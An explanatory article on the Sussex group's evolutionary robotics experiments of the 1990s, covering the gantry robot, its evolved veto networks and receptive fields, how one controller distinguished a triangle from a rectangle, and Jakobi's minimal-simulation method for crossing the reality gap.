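# Minimal visual cues in the evolved controllers of the Sussex gantry robot

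## How did researchers at Sussex evolve robots that could see?

In 1994, Inman Harvey, Phil Husbands and Dave Cliff at the University of Sussex reported that they had used artificial evolution to produce a small neural network that steered a camera-carrying robot towards a white paper triangle and away from a white paper rectangle. When they analysed the network, they found that it distinguished the shapes using only the brightness of two patches of the camera image and the robot's own turning, without anything resembling a general perception of shape.

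The work is an example of evolutionary robotics, which develops a robot's control system through copying, variation and selection instead of designing it. Floreano, a roboticist at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology, credits the three with introducing the term. Such experiments usually evolve a controller, the neural network that turns the robot's sensor readings into motor commands. The network is a set of simple units that pass numbers to one another along links, and the pattern of links determines how the robot moves when its readings change.

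### Breeding a controller

The procedure starts with a population of genotypes, typically a few dozen. A genotype is a string of symbols or numbers from which a computer program can build one controller. The first strings are usually random, so most of the controllers are useless. The program builds each controller in turn, lets it drive the robot for a fixed time and scores the robot's behaviour with a fitness function, a formula that produces a single number. The formula might add up how close the robot was to a target at regular intervals.

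Selection then gives genotypes with high scores more copies in the next generation than genotypes with low scores. The copying is deliberately imperfect. Mutation changes occasional symbols at random, and crossover combines parts of two parents' strings into one offspring. Most of these changes do harm or make no difference, but occasionally one raises the score, and selection spreads it through the population. The cycle then repeats with the new generation.

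In the Sussex experiments, controllers did not learn during a trial. The genotype fixed their wiring, and all improvement happened between generations. The fitness function did not depend on what happened inside the network. Cliff, Husbands and Harvey (1992), in *Evolving Visually Guided Robots*, described the method as shifting effort from specifying how a robot should produce a behaviour to specifying what the behaviour should be. One of their fitness functions rewarded a simulated robot for travelling far and staying near the middle of a round room. Light was not part of the function, but the robots evolved to steer by it because that was a good way to avoid the walls.

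### The case against designing by hand

Harvey, Husbands and Cliff (1992), in *Issues in Evolutionary Robotics*, argued for evolution under the heading "Interesting robots are too difficult to design". They contrasted it with two rival approaches. Traditional robotics divided the problem into perception, planning and action and worked on each separately. They judged that this had produced fragile machines that needed too much computation. Rodney Brooks's group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology instead wired up one simple behaviour all the way from sensor to motor, debugged it thoroughly, then added the next behaviour as a layer on top.

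The Sussex group preferred the layered approach but doubted that it would go much further. Layers interact both inside the robot and through the world outside it, since a layer that moves the robot changes the readings that every other layer receives. The number of possible interactions grows much faster than the number of layers, and a human designer has to foresee them. An evolutionary procedure does not require this foresight, because it tests the whole robot in its surroundings and keeps the designs that score well.

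Harvey and colleagues also argued in that 1992 paper that a network full of loops and delays is hard to understand, but that if it is evolved, "it may not be necessary to analyse how it works", provided one can judge how good the resulting behaviour is. The group still analysed its networks carefully, which is how it found the two brightness readings.

This argument is a forecast about complicated robots, and the 1994 tasks hardly test it. A competent programmer would probably have needed only an afternoon to write a routine that drove the robot towards a white patch on a dark wall. The researchers called their experiments preliminary and wanted to know whether the method worked at all outside a simulation. Simple tasks were reasonable for that purpose, but they cannot show that evolution beats hand design.

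### Why the eye evolved too

Anyone who designs a robot's eye by hand has to decide how many points of the image to sample, how wide a view to take in, and whether to sample more finely in some directions than in others. The right choices depend on the task and on the network that will use the readings. Cliff, Harvey and Husbands (1993), in *Explorations in Evolutionary Robotics*, therefore wanted the visual morphology, meaning the number, position and size of the visual inputs, to evolve together with the network. A visual input is a single brightness value from the camera that reaches the network. For similar reasons, they chose simple units and links as the network's building blocks over the instructions of a high-level programming language, which carries its designer's ideas about how the job ought to be done.

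They also wanted very few visual inputs. Computer vision at the time commonly used images of 512 by 512 pixels, or about 262,000 values, and Cliff and colleagues aimed for at least two or three orders of magnitude fewer. They took insects, which get by on coarse vision, as their model. They suggested thinking of a simple animal's photoreceptors as local brightness detectors rather than as the pixels of a picture. If the patch of view directly overhead suddenly goes dark while everything else stays the same, something is probably about to land on the animal, and it should move away. It can do this without an internal image of the falling object.

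The researchers' preference for minimal vision came before the results. They built their apparatus to find out how little vision a robot could manage with. Researchers at Sussex have continued to evolve eye and controller together. *Recent advances in evolutionary and bio-inspired adaptive robotics* (Husbands, Shim and colleagues, 2021) describes a wheeled robot controlled by a circuit evolved directly on a reconfigurable transistor chip. The circuit receives visual input through five small image filters, and the genotype sets the position, size and type of each.

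### From simulated light to real light

The group's first robots that could see, in 1992 and 1993, existed only in simulation. Each had touch sensors and two photoreceptors. The genotype set the photoreceptors' width of view and their angle from straight ahead. The best robots kept clear of the black walls of a round room or found its centre by vision alone.

Simulating the light took the most computing time. The program used ray tracing, a graphics technique that calculates the brightness at a point by following individual rays through a model of the scene. Cliff and colleagues reported in 1992 that the computing time rose roughly in proportion to the number of objects in the room, which made it practical to simulate an empty cylinder but not a cluttered office. Simulated light also might not resemble real light closely enough for a controller evolved under one to work under the other. A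 real lens avoids both problems because it forms a correct image of any scene almost instantly, however cluttered the scene is.

The obstacle was then the robot, because evolution needs hundreds of unattended trials, each starting from a known place and each scored. In *Seeing the Light*, Harvey, Husbands and Cliff (1994) mention the idea of a fleet of mobile robots with radio links and recharging stations, then describe the much cheaper machine they built instead.

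### The gantry robot

The machine is a frame over a small arena. A horizontal girder slides along rails at the sides of the frame, a platform slides along the girder, and the robot hangs from the platform. The robot is a cylinder about 15 centimetres across, with no wheels or onboard computer. A small monochrome camera in the box at its top points straight down at a mirror tilted at 45 degrees, which gives it a horizontal view, as through an upside-down periscope. The robot faces another way by turning only the mirror, in steps of 3.75 degrees, so the camera doesn't rotate and its cables don't tangle.

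The controller, though, drives the machine as if it were a small vehicle with two wheels. It outputs a speed for a left wheel, A, and a right wheel, B, each a whole number from −2 to 2. A computer then calculates how such a vehicle would move. If the robot faces direction φ, the girder and platform should travel at (A + B) sin φ along one axis of the frame and (A + B) cos φ along the other, while the mirror should turn at (A − B) divided by the vehicle's effective diameter. Equal speeds move the robot in a straight line, and equal and opposite speeds turn it on the spot. Stepper motors, which advance in small exact increments, produce the calculated motion. Nick Jakobi, a Sussex researcher who later used the same machine, called it a "hardware simulation" of a wheeled robot in *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope-of-Noise Hypothesis* (1997).

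Three computers run the apparatus. One processes the camera image. Another runs the neural network during a trial and does the breeding between generations, which takes a trivial amount of time compared with the trials. The third, a single circuit board, drives the motors and reads a touch-sensitive disc at the bottom of the robot. The scoring program can get the robot's exact position and heading from this board at any moment, but the controller never receives that information. After each trial the gantry automatically carries the robot back to its starting corner, so the apparatus can run unattended for long periods.

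The gantry robot differed from a wheeled robot in how it turned, which matters for all its later behaviour. The software gave it momentum when it travelled, so that it took about two seconds to reach full speed, but none when it turned, because the mirror was so light. It could therefore turn more quickly and easily than a heavy vehicle. Many of the random controllers in early populations made the robot spin jerkily on the spot, which puzzled the researchers until they traced it to this difference in momentum. Harvey and colleagues never moved an evolved controller from the gantry to a robot with real wheels, and thought the limitations of the set-up would probably cause problems if anyone tried.

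The real optics also introduced unplanned cues. Two thin bolts joined the lower half of the robot to the upper, and whenever the mirror faced one of them, the bolt appeared in the image as a dark bar two or three pixels wide. In principle, a controller could have used these bars to tell when it was facing either of two fixed directions. The dark walls were also uneven in shade, and the patches offered rough landmarks. Individual pixels varied by up to 2 units on a scale of 0 to 15, even when the robot stood still under the fluorescent ceiling lights with most daylight screened off.

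### Three receptive fields

The camera system delivered a 64 by 64 pixel image fifty times a second. The controller received only the average brightness of a few circular patches of that image, called receptive fields. The genotype specified each field's diameter and its position, given as a distance and an angle from the centre of the view. A field could be up to about 16 degrees wide and lie up to about 22 degrees off centre, within a total view of about 60 degrees. The vision computer calculated each field's brightness by averaging 25 pixels scattered across the patch and rounding the result to a whole number from 0 to 15.

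The hardware could have handled up to 256 such fields, but the 1994 genotype specified exactly three. Meyer, Husbands and Harvey (1998) give the same number in their survey in *Evolutionary Robotics*. A controller therefore received three numbers, each with sixteen possible values, from an image of 4,096 pixels.

The network that approached the triangle used two visual inputs out of a possible three. Evolution could change the position and size of each input's field, and could leave a field unconnected to anything useful, but it could not add more than three. The experiment shows that two well-placed inputs can be enough for this task, but it leaves open whether evolution would have settled on so few if the genotype had offered many.

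### The veto network

In 1994, Harvey and colleagues used the same type of network as in their simulations, mainly because they already understood its properties well. They regarded it as one of the weakest types they could have chosen. Each network had seven input units, three for the receptive fields and four for touch, and four output units, two for each imaginary wheel. Each wheel's speed was the difference between its two outputs, so it could be positive or negative. The genotype could add any number of units between the inputs and outputs, with links in any direction, including loops.

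The links came in two kinds. An excitatory link carries a number between 0 and 1, and the receiving unit adds up whatever arrives on all of its excitatory links. To this sum it adds a little random noise, drawn evenly from between −0.1 and +0.1. Call the total x. The unit's excitatory output is then F(x), where

- F(x) = 0 if x is 0 or less,
- F(x) = x/2 if x lies between 0 and 2,
- F(x) = 1 if x is 2 or more.

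An inhibitory link works as a veto. When the sum of a unit's excitatory inputs passes 0.75, the unit sends a signal down its inhibitory links, and any unit that receives the signal has its excitatory output cut to zero for as long as the signal lasts. A unit whose inputs total 0.7 passes on about 0.35 and vetoes nothing. If the total rises to 0.8, the unit passes on only slightly more, about 0.4, but it now cuts off the excitatory output of every unit at the far end of its inhibitory links. A small rise in brightness can therefore switch the robot from one movement to another. Cliff and colleagues, who called their version crude but effective, took the idea from invertebrate nervous systems and gave the example of a neuron in the locust's visual system that other cells shut off in a similar way.

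Every link had the same strength and delay, so evolution could adjust only the number of extra units, which units connected to which, whether each link excited or vetoed, and where the receptive fields lay.

The researchers deliberately added noise to the network because they expected it to enrich the network's behaviour, and because any physical circuit would be noisy anyway. Noise can also keep a robot moving in total darkness, since a unit that feeds its own output back into itself can build up a signal from noise alone. In the earlier simulations, one wheel of a successful robot ran permanently this way.

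Because activity can circulate inside such a network, the robot's movement need not follow its visual inputs from moment to moment. Closed-loop control keeps using visual inputs to steer the robot until it reaches the target. Open-loop control, once triggered, continues the movement without using them further. Jakobi notes that engineers have long known closed-loop control, which corrects itself, to be more robust to noise and error. But he adds that an open-loop or "ballistic" strategy can be good enough when the task allows it, as when firing a shotgun at a barn door from five paces.

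### How the runs of 1994 worked

Each of the 30 genotypes in the population had a fixed-length string of bits for the three receptive fields and a variable-length string of characters for the network. Crossover and mutation acted on both. Mutation changed on average one bit in the part for the receptive fields and 1.8 in the part for the network. The best genotype in each generation was twice as likely to breed as the middle-ranking one, and it passed unaltered into the next generation so that a good controller could not be lost by chance.

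Testing a whole generation took about an hour and a half, or three minutes for each controller. In that time a controller had four trials of about 25 seconds, from four different starting directions. Its fitness was the worst of the four scores, so reaching the target from three directions by luck would not make up for missing it from the fourth. In the group's earlier simulation of robots with only touch sensors, Harvey and colleagues found that scoring robots by their average gave better average performance but very poor results on the bad runs, while scoring them by their worst run brought the worst and average results close together.

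The researchers set the tasks in order of difficulty and started each later one from a population that had succeeded at the task before. For the first, they covered one long wall of the arena with white paper, 150 centimetres wide and 22 high. The program measured the robot's distance from the opposite wall twenty times during a trial, and the fitness was the sum of those distances. Two runs from random populations made little progress in 15 generations because nearly all random controllers were about equally bad. The differences in their scores were mostly noise, so selection could not reliably pick out the better ones.

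The researchers then watched a random population of 30 controllers for what they called "interesting" behaviour. Two of the controllers drove forwards in a way that changed when the white target came into view. The researchers filled the population with copies of one of these two and started again. In two runs from this population, very fit controllers appeared in fewer than ten generations. The best of them turned on the spot until the white wall came into view, drove straight at it and stopped on arrival. They had no sense of touch, because a software error, discovered only later, had switched off the touch sensors.

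The researchers had a theoretical reason for choosing a genotype by eye. In an ordinary genetic algorithm, crossover combines good parts from different parents. With networks, two unrelated genotypes may each produce promising behaviour, but a splice of the two will almost always produce useless behaviour, because the parts of one don't work in the wiring of the other. Crossover becomes useful only when the parents are already closely related. In a random population, one lucky genotype would therefore take over during the early generations, and choosing that genotype by eye saves time. Harvey had worked out how evolution proceeds in such closely related populations. In the University of Sussex's obituary of Harvey (2026), Husbands credits Harvey's doctoral thesis with providing the theoretical foundations of the group's work in the 1990s.

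Besides saving time, this choice gave evolution a founder that already had a rough link between brightness and movement, and a human observer had picked it for that reason. Harvey and colleagues acknowledged this and spoke of "human-directed evolution". They also warned that their successes with hand-picked founders were too few to be statistically meaningful.

For the second task, the researchers replaced the white wall with a strip of white paper 22 centimetres wide, placed about two-thirds of the way along, away from the robot's starting corner. The fitness function now penalised the robot's distance from the middle of the strip. Evolution resumed from the twelfth generation of a run on the wide target, and within six more generations it produced a controller that found the strip reliably. The controller also coped with random starting places, targets in other positions, smaller targets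 and targets of other shapes, though it had not evolved under any of these conditions. It also followed a white cylinder that they pushed around the arena.

The controller that did best on the wide target did very badly on the narrow one, and a different member of the same population led at the start of the narrow-target stage. For comparison, the researchers also ran the narrow-target task directly from copies of the founder, skipping the wide target. High scorers took 15 generations to appear and did much worse in the broader tests. This favours working up from easy tasks to harder ones, but it compares only one run with another, and the researchers called the result no more than suggestive.

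The researchers then fixed a white rectangle and a white isosceles triangle to one wall, both 21 centimetres wide and 29.5 high, and started the robot near the opposite wall from four positions and headings chosen to favour neither shape. Jakobi, describing the experiment three years later, gives somewhat different dimensions of 20 centimetres wide and 22.5 high, which would make the rectangle nearly square. The fitness function again took twenty measurements in each trial. At each one, the robot gained points for how much closer it was to the triangle than the gantry's origin was, and three times as many if it was within a set distance of the triangle. It lost points only within the same distance of the rectangle, and lost more the closer it was. Because the formula used only distances and not edges, corners or outlines, any arrangement of fields and links that brought the robot to the right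 place would score as well as any other.

The run began with the last generation from the narrow-target task, so its controllers descended, through two earlier tasks, from the single founder that the researchers had picked by eye. After about 15 generations, some controllers approached the triangle and not the rectangle from all four starting positions. At an hour and a half per generation, that would be about 22 hours of machine time, though Jakobi puts it at about 36, perhaps counting part of the earlier stages. The researchers tested roughly a thousand controllers across all three stages, which is very few, since by Jakobi's account an evolutionary run typically needs hundreds of thousands of tests.

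## How did the first successful controller tell a triangle from a rectangle?

The controller drove the robot forward when one patch of the camera image was bright and another was dark, and turned it otherwise. Near the white triangle, a very small turn restored this combination, so the robot kept going. Near the white rectangle, the combination disappeared and the robot swung away. Harvey and colleagues worked this out by analysing the fittest controller of the run.

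### What the score rewarded

The fitness function for the two shapes, E3, adds up a reward R for being near the triangle, less a penalty P for being near the rectangle:

E3 = the sum of (R − P) over all twenty measurements.

Let d1 be the robot's distance from the triangle at a given moment, and D1 the triangle's fixed distance from the origin, the zero point of the gantry's coordinates. Let d2 and D2 be the same distances for the rectangle, and I the distance between the two shapes. Then

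- R = D1 − d1 if d1 is above a certain threshold,
- R = 3 × (D1 − d1) if d1 is below it,
- P = 0 if d2 is above the same threshold,
- P = a penalty that depends on D2 − d2 and on I if d2 is below it.

The paper gives no value for the threshold, so the figures here are invented to show its effect. If the triangle is 100 centimetres from the origin and the threshold is 30, a robot 80 centimetres from the triangle earns 20 points at that measurement, and a robot 31 centimetres away earns 69. At 29 centimetres, the robot is inside the threshold and earns 213. A robot that reached this zone halfway through the trial and stayed would collect ten rewards of about that size, so the formula favoured arriving early and remaining. The distance I was more than twice the threshold, which kept the bonus zone around the triangle from overlapping the penalty zone around the rectangle.

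E3 uses only distances, so the same path would have scored the same without the paper on the wall.

A controller also lost little under the formula if it headed for the rectangle first and turned away in time. Both shapes hung on one wall and the robot started near the opposite one, so a robot moving towards the rectangle also got closer to the triangle at first, which raised its reward. The penalty stayed at zero until the robot entered the rectangle's zone. The fittest controller often set off towards the rectangle first.

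### From one field to two

Harvey and colleagues had also analysed the best controller from the narrow-target task, the stage from which this run started. Its main rule used only receptive field 1. If that field was bright, the robot drove straight ahead. If both fields were dark, it turned on the spot. If field 1 was dark and field 2 was fairly bright, it moved in a circle of medium radius, which helped it to follow a moving target.

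Such a controller would presumably have driven toward the rectangle as readily as toward the triangle, since both were white. To score well on E3, its descendants needed a condition for driving forward that the triangle met and the rectangle either did not meet or met only briefly.

The evolved controller used fields 1 and 2 at the same time, and the third field had no effect on behaviour. A bright field 1, which had sent the robot forward in the earlier controller, now made it turn, and forward movement depended on field 2. The active part of the network, which excludes units, links and visual inputs that don't affect behaviour, had ten units.

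### The rule inside the network

Call the brightness of field 1 v1 and the brightness of field 2 v2. Unit 0 receives v1 and unit 1 receives v2. Units 12 and 13 are the two outputs for one wheel, 12 driving it forwards and 13 backwards, and unit 14 drives the other wheel forwards. Harvey and colleagues describe what the network does with each combination of the two readings:

| v1 | v2 | Inside the network | Movement |
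|---|---|---|---|
| low | low | Units 3, 5, 6 and 11 produce a turn | rotates on the spot |
| high | low | Unit 0 excites unit 14 | rotates |
| medium high | medium high | Signals from unit 1 to units 12 and 13 roughly cancel out, while unit 14 is strongly active | rotates |
| high | high | Unit 0 vetoes unit 4 and unit 13 vetoes itself, which leaves only unit 14 active | rotates |
| low | high | Units 12 and 14 are active, with unit 4 as a relay, and unit 13 is silent | goes straight |

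When unit 14 is active alone, one wheel runs forwards and the other stands still, so the robot turns. When units 12 and 14 are both active and nothing opposes them, both wheels run forwards and the robot goes straight. In visual terms, the robot goes forward if field 2 is bright and field 1 is dark, and otherwise turns.

The veto links explain why the table has separate rows for "medium high" and "high". The line between the two rows presumably lies at the veto threshold of 0.75. When field 2 is moderately bright, unit 1 excites both outputs of the same wheel, which work against each other, so the wheel stays still. When field 2 is brighter, unit 13 shuts itself off and unit 12 can drive the wheel forwards. A bright field 1 prevents this by making unit 0 veto unit 4. Harvey and colleagues do not explain why unit 12 also shuts off when both fields are bright, although the turn they describe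 requires it.

The turning in the dark seems to come from the network's touch inputs. Unit 5 was one of the four touch inputs in the narrow-target controller, and if the numbering stayed the same, so were units 3, 4 and 6. Evolution had apparently built them into the circuits for searching and steering, although their sensors had nothing to touch while the robot was clear of the walls.

### Why two patches can be enough

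Harvey and colleagues attributed the robot's success to the layout of the two fields "relative to the geometry of the triangle". They show the layout in a small drawing without coordinates, but a simplified case illustrates the principle.

Suppose field 1 lies directly above field 2, and at some distance from the wall they cover two spots on it, one 10 centimetres above the other. As the robot turns, the spots slide sideways along the wall. Because the rectangle's edges are vertical, both spots pass from black to white together and back to black together. The two readings are therefore always alike, and the robot never gets the combination that makes it drive forward.

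The triangle was 21 centimetres wide at the base and 29.5 centimetres high, so each side sloped inwards by about 0.36 centimetres for every centimetre of height. The edge was therefore about 3.6 centimetres further in at the level of the upper spot than at the level of the lower one. Along each side, this left a strip about 3.6 centimetres wide where the lower spot fell on white paper and the upper one on the dark wall, and the robot drove forward when the spots were in that strip.

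The real fields lay along a diagonal rather than one directly above the other, according to Kato and Floreano's *An Evolutionary Active-Vision System*, which compares the Sussex robot with a shape-recognising system the two roboticists had evolved. This makes the difference between the shapes less clear-cut. If the upper spot in the example also lies 5 centimetres to one side, the rectangle has a strip 5 centimetres wide at one edge where the lower spot is on white and the upper one on black. The corresponding strip on the triangle is about 8.6 centimetres wide, so a turning robot is more likely to set off towards the triangle, but it can also set off towards the edge of the rectangle.

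### Two approaches

Harvey and colleagues saw both happen. When a trial begins with the robot facing a dark stretch of wall, both readings are low, so the robot rotates on the spot and its two fields sweep along the walls. If the rectangle comes into view first, the robot keeps turning while field 1 alone is on the white paper, and then while both fields are. It stops turning only when field 1 has passed beyond the far edge and field 2 is still on the paper. Now v2 is high and v1 is low, and the robot drives straight at the edge of the rectangle.

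As the robot gets closer, the rectangle fills more of the view until both fields are on white paper. Unit 0 vetoes unit 4, leaving only unit 14 active, and the robot begins to turn again. In the runs that Harvey and colleagues describe, this turn brought it towards the triangle.

An approach to the triangle began the same way, with field 2 on white paper, field 1 on the dark wall and the robot moving in a straight line. The triangle also grew in the robot's view until field 1 brightened and the robot started to turn. But this turn very quickly took field 1 off the white paper while field 2 stayed on it. The robot was soon driving forward again, and it usually reached the triangle with only a slight deflection.

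The gantry's mechanics probably helped, because the robot turned without momentum and could start or stop a turn almost instantly. A heavier vehicle might have turned too far and lost the triangle from field 2 as well.

The robot's behaviour when it reached the triangle depended on its heading. Sometimes it stopped, and sometimes it rotated slowly away from the triangle and then looped back towards it. E3 did not favour stopping, because a robot that looped inside the bonus zone still earned triple rewards.

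When the robot sets off, its two readings can be the same for either shape. It ends up at the triangle because its approach changes the readings differently for each shape. A fixed camera with the same two fields could not have used this difference. Kato and Floreano summarise the strategy as concentrating on the edges of the shapes and using the difference in brightness between the two fields to trigger either a turn or a straight run. They stress that it worked because the readings kept updating as the camera swept over the scene.

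### Was there a triangle anywhere in the network?

Such mechanisms became evidence in a wider dispute about vision. Much of computer vision followed the neuroscientist David Marr, who in 1982 described seeing as a series of steps that turn a flat image into an internal three-dimensional model. Dave Cliff and his Sussex colleague Jason Noble questioned whether evolved systems work this way.

Cliff and Noble (1997), in *Knowledge-based vision and simple visual machines*, called the triangle experiment "a simple visual categorization task". As far as they knew, no analysis of this or several other evolved robots had found one that built an internal description of the scene and acted on it, although they thought an engineer could easily have solved the task that way.

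They illustrated the point with a vehicle borrowed from the neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg. It has a light sensor and a motor on each side, and a wire runs from each sensor through an amplifier to the motor on the opposite side. If a lamp stands to the left, the left sensor gives the stronger signal, the right wheel turns faster and the vehicle swings left until it faces the lamp. Only the two wires and two amplifiers link the sensors to the motors, but somebody who saw just the behaviour might suppose that the vehicle measured the two signals, compared them with stored values and chose a movement.

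The shape controller fits their claim in at least one respect. According to the table, no unit in the network is active for the triangle and inactive for the rectangle. The robot moves forward when units 12 and 14 are active and unit 13 is inactive, and this state occurs at the edge of either shape. The network also doesn't store an outline to compare with what is in view.

Cliff and Noble reject calling that forward-driving state a crude detector of sloping edges, or saying that the robot mistakes the rectangle's edge for a sloping one and then corrects itself. In their view, something is a representation only if it can misrepresent and there is somebody for whom it stands for something else. The word "mast" represents part of a ship to readers of English because they read it that way. The activity of unit 12 drives a wheel, and nothing in the controller reads it. On this account, only the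 person watching the robot can say that it has made a mistake.

The argument depends on a demanding definition of representation. A looser definition counts any internal state that usually occurs with some feature of the world and guides action. Under that definition, the network could be said to represent an edge, but it would still be hard to find anything in it that represents a triangle.

Cliff and Noble also admitted that the researchers who built these robots mostly doubted the value of representations, and asked whether they had failed to find any because they had "a vested interest" in not finding them. That worry is fair for a large network, where an analyst has to choose what to look for, but less serious for a controller with ten units and two brightness values. But Cliff and Noble did not reanalyse the shape controller. Their detailed example was the earlier simulated robots that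 found the centre of a round room.

### How strong the evidence was

The paper by Harvey and colleagues takes up ten pages of the conference volume, going by the page numbers on Harvey's list of publications. The experiment with the two shapes fills one short section, and the researchers said they would describe it only "very briefly". They reported a single evolutionary run and analysed only the fittest controller. They drew its path in four trials. In two of these the robot started directly facing one of the shapes, and in the other two it started midway between them, once facing the wall and once facing away from it. They added that it behaved very similarly from many other starting points near the far wall, but they didn't give the number of trials or failures. Jakobi later put the reliability of such controllers at about 80 percent under restricted lighting, a figure he got from Husbands.

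Harvey and colleagues do not mention a trial with the two shapes swapped, which is the most important missing test. The robot always turns in the same direction when only unit 14 is active. That turn took it away from the rectangle and round to the triangle, so the triangle must have been on that side. With the shapes swapped, the same turn would have taken the robot away from the triangle, and it would have had to sweep across most of the arena before meeting it again. It might still have succeeded, but a trial lasted only about 25 seconds. A swap would also have shown whether fixed cues, such as the uneven shading of the walls, were helping the controller. When Jakobi evolved new controllers for the task three years later, he put the triangle on the left in half of the trials and on the right in the rest.

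The researchers also report no tests with other shapes, although they had tested the narrow-target controller more broadly. If the fields were arranged as in the simplified case, with field 1 directly above field 2, then by the rule for the two shapes the robot should ignore a triangle standing on its point, because along its sides the upper spot would be on white paper and the lower one on the dark wall. It should also approach many white figures that get narrower towards the top, whether or not they are triangles. Either result would have shown more about what the robot responded to than further successes with the original pair.

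Members of the group soon returned to the subject. In *Artificial Evolution*, Husbands et al. (1997) centred on a case study of a robot whose network and visual morphology evolved together. The subtitle of Harvey and Husbands' *Evolving minimal sensorimotor systems* mentions rectangles and triangles.

Some later descriptions disagree with the original about basic facts. Kato and Floreano first say that the robot approached the rectangle and avoided the triangle, but they describe the task correctly a few sentences later. Jakobi gives different measurements, with the shapes exactly as high as the arena walls, at 22.5 centimetres. The original shapes were almost exactly the size of A4 paper and would have stuck out above walls of that height, so Jakobi may have been describing the arena as it was in 1997. He also calls the triangle equilateral, but an equilateral triangle of the width he gives,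 20 centimetres, would be only about 17 centimetres high. These discrepancies don't affect the principle of the mechanism, which needs one shape with sloping sides and one without.

Harvey and colleagues concluded that tasks like this "can be achieved with extremely minimal vision systems and very small networks". A single working controller is enough to establish that if it really was responding to the shapes, which is why the missing exchange matters. They also concluded that they had demonstrated the effectiveness of evolving the visual morphology together with the network. They had shown that the two could evolve together and produce a robot that did the task. But they report no run with fixed fields, so the experiment doesn't show whether this worked better than placing the fields by hand and evolving only the network.

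## What happened when the lighting could no longer be relied on?

Before the Sussex group shielded the gantry from the windows, Harvey and colleagues found that controllers evolved in daylight did badly at night under artificial light alone, and that those evolved at night did badly by day. This did not surprise them, because each controller's test lasted only about three minutes. A whole run could span a day and a night, but the thirty controllers in any one generation competed under much the same light, so selection could not favour those that would also cope with different light.

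The researchers screened off most of the daylight while the shape controllers evolved. This kept the lighting steady, but the controllers still depended on it just as much. The 80 percent reliability that Jakobi quotes held only while the lighting stayed within certain limits. The controllers failed if someone opened the laboratory blinds during the day, or if the overhead lights were not on in the right way.

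The group then hung a set of lamps above the arena, each switching on and off at a different frequency. *Better Living Through Chemistry*, a later paper by Husbands, Smith and colleagues on the same robot, reports that the illumination at any point could then vary by up to 100 percent. The earlier controllers failed completely under the "disco lights", as people at Sussex called them.

Jakobi does not explain the failure, but his figures for the flashing arena suggest a reason. On the camera's scale of 0 to 15, a pixel aimed at white paper read 14 or 15, while a pixel aimed at the dark wall could read anything from 0 to 13. The 1994 shape controller drove forward when field 2 was bright and field 1 was dark, and its veto links switched at 0.75. If the camera's scale was mapped evenly onto 0 to 1, that threshold lay at about 11, and a bare wall under the lamps could exceed it. Field 1 could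 then read "bright" while it was still on the wall beside the triangle, and the robot would turn away. On an empty stretch of wall, field 2 could read "bright" and field 1 "dark", and the robot would drive forward with no target in front of it.

### Why Jakobi went back to simulation

The group had built the gantry to avoid simulating light, which was slow to compute and might not resemble real light. But tests on the real robot could run only in real time. A controller that has to work under many kinds of lighting needs to be tested under many kinds, and by 1997 nobody had evolved such a controller on the real gantry. Jakobi therefore looked for a simulation that ran quickly and still produced controllers that worked on the real machine. Roboticists call the difference between a simulation and the real world the reality gap.

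An obvious way to narrow the gap is to make the simulation more accurate. Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey tried this in *Noise and The Reality Gap* with the Khepera, a wheeled robot less than 6 centimetres across. They measured how its sensors and motors behaved, fitted equations to the measurements, and used the resulting simulation to evolve controllers for two tasks, avoiding obstacles and approaching a lamp. For each task, they did five runs with no simulated noise, five with as much noise as they had measured, and five with twice as much.

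The researchers then loaded the controllers into the real robot and scored by eye, out of 10, how closely its behaviour matched the simulation. The measured noise level gave average scores of 8 and 7.8 on the two tasks, while the other levels averaged between 5.4 and 6.8. These scores were subjective and came from the people who had built the simulation, but two of the individual failures are informative even if the scores are unreliable.

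One controller, evolved without noise, avoided obstacles by turning exactly 90 degrees each time, which kept the simulated robot circling the room indefinitely. The real robot's turns varied slightly, so it drifted off this circuit and hit obstacles on the side where its network did not respond to them.

The other controller had evolved with double noise to approach the lamp. It used two light sensors, one on each side, and each drove the opposite wheel. When the robot faced the lamp directly, too little light reached either sensor to register. In the simulation, the heavy noise sometimes pushed both readings over the minimum at once, which drove the robot forward. The real robot had less noise, so this hardly ever happened. Instead, the robot jittered from side to side, crept towards the lamp and occasionally backed all the way into the rear wall.

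The second failure shows that adding plenty of noise is not enough to make up for a simulation's mistakes. If the same noise is present in every trial, a controller can evolve to need it. Jakobi concluded that conditions had to change between trials as well as during them. A controller that needed heavy noise would then fail whenever a trial had little.

### The method

A minimal simulation models only the few facts a behaviour needs and randomises everything else so that controllers cannot rely on it. Jakobi sets out the method step by step in *Running Across the Reality Gap*. The builder first defines the task precisely, including the range of conditions under which the robot must perform it. The builder then identifies a "base set", the real-world features and processes that matter for the task.

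The builder then models the base set as simply as possible. The model has to resemble reality only while the robot is doing the task properly. For example, when Jakobi simulated an eight-legged robot, he did not try to work out what happens when two legs collide or the belly drags along the floor. A robot that is walking well never gets into those situations, so errors in simulating them do not matter.

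The program must still give some value to everything outside the base set. The builder varies these values so widely from trial to trial that a controller depending on any of them will do well in some trials and badly in others. The builder also varies the base set, but only by about as much as the model is likely to be wrong, which favours controllers that tolerate the model's errors. Each controller must also have enough trials for a high score to be good evidence that it is reliable.

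Jakobi first tried the method on a Khepera in a T-shaped maze. As the robot drove up the stem of the T, it passed a light on one side, and at the junction it had to turn towards that side. His simulation contained only straight corridors, which are easy to model, and no junction. When the simulated robot had gone far enough along one corridor, the program moved it to the middle of another and rotated it by 90 degrees. It then faced a wall with open corridor on either side, as it would at a real junction.

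The simulation was wrong only behind the robot, where it had a solid wall and the real maze had an opening. Jakobi therefore made the sensor readings from that stretch of wall arbitrary, setting them high in some trials, low in others and random in the rest. One evolved controller then drove a real Khepera robot through the maze 60 times, in corridors of three widths, and the robot turned the right way every time.

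If the builder of a minimal simulation randomises too much, no controller can cope and nothing useful evolves. The builder also decides in advance which features of the world a controller may use. A controller evolved on a real robot may come to use a feature that nobody had considered, and Jakobi acknowledged that a minimal simulation rules this out.

### The simulated arena

For the gantry robot, Jakobi's base set consisted of the way the robot moved in response to motor signals and the brightness of pixels aimed at the arena walls. He replaced the circular receptive fields of 1994 with single pixels, which was a smaller change than it sounds because each field had been the average of 25 pixels. More importantly, he dropped the limit of three visual inputs and let the genotype determine how many pixels the network received, as well as where they lay in the image.

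To find a pixel's value, the program first worked out what the pixel was aimed at. The mirror was about 19.5 centimetres above the floor and the walls were 22.5 centimetres high. If a pixel points at an angle ψ above the horizontal and its line of sight reaches the wall after a horizontal distance d, it meets the wall at the height

h = d × tan ψ + 19.5 centimetres.

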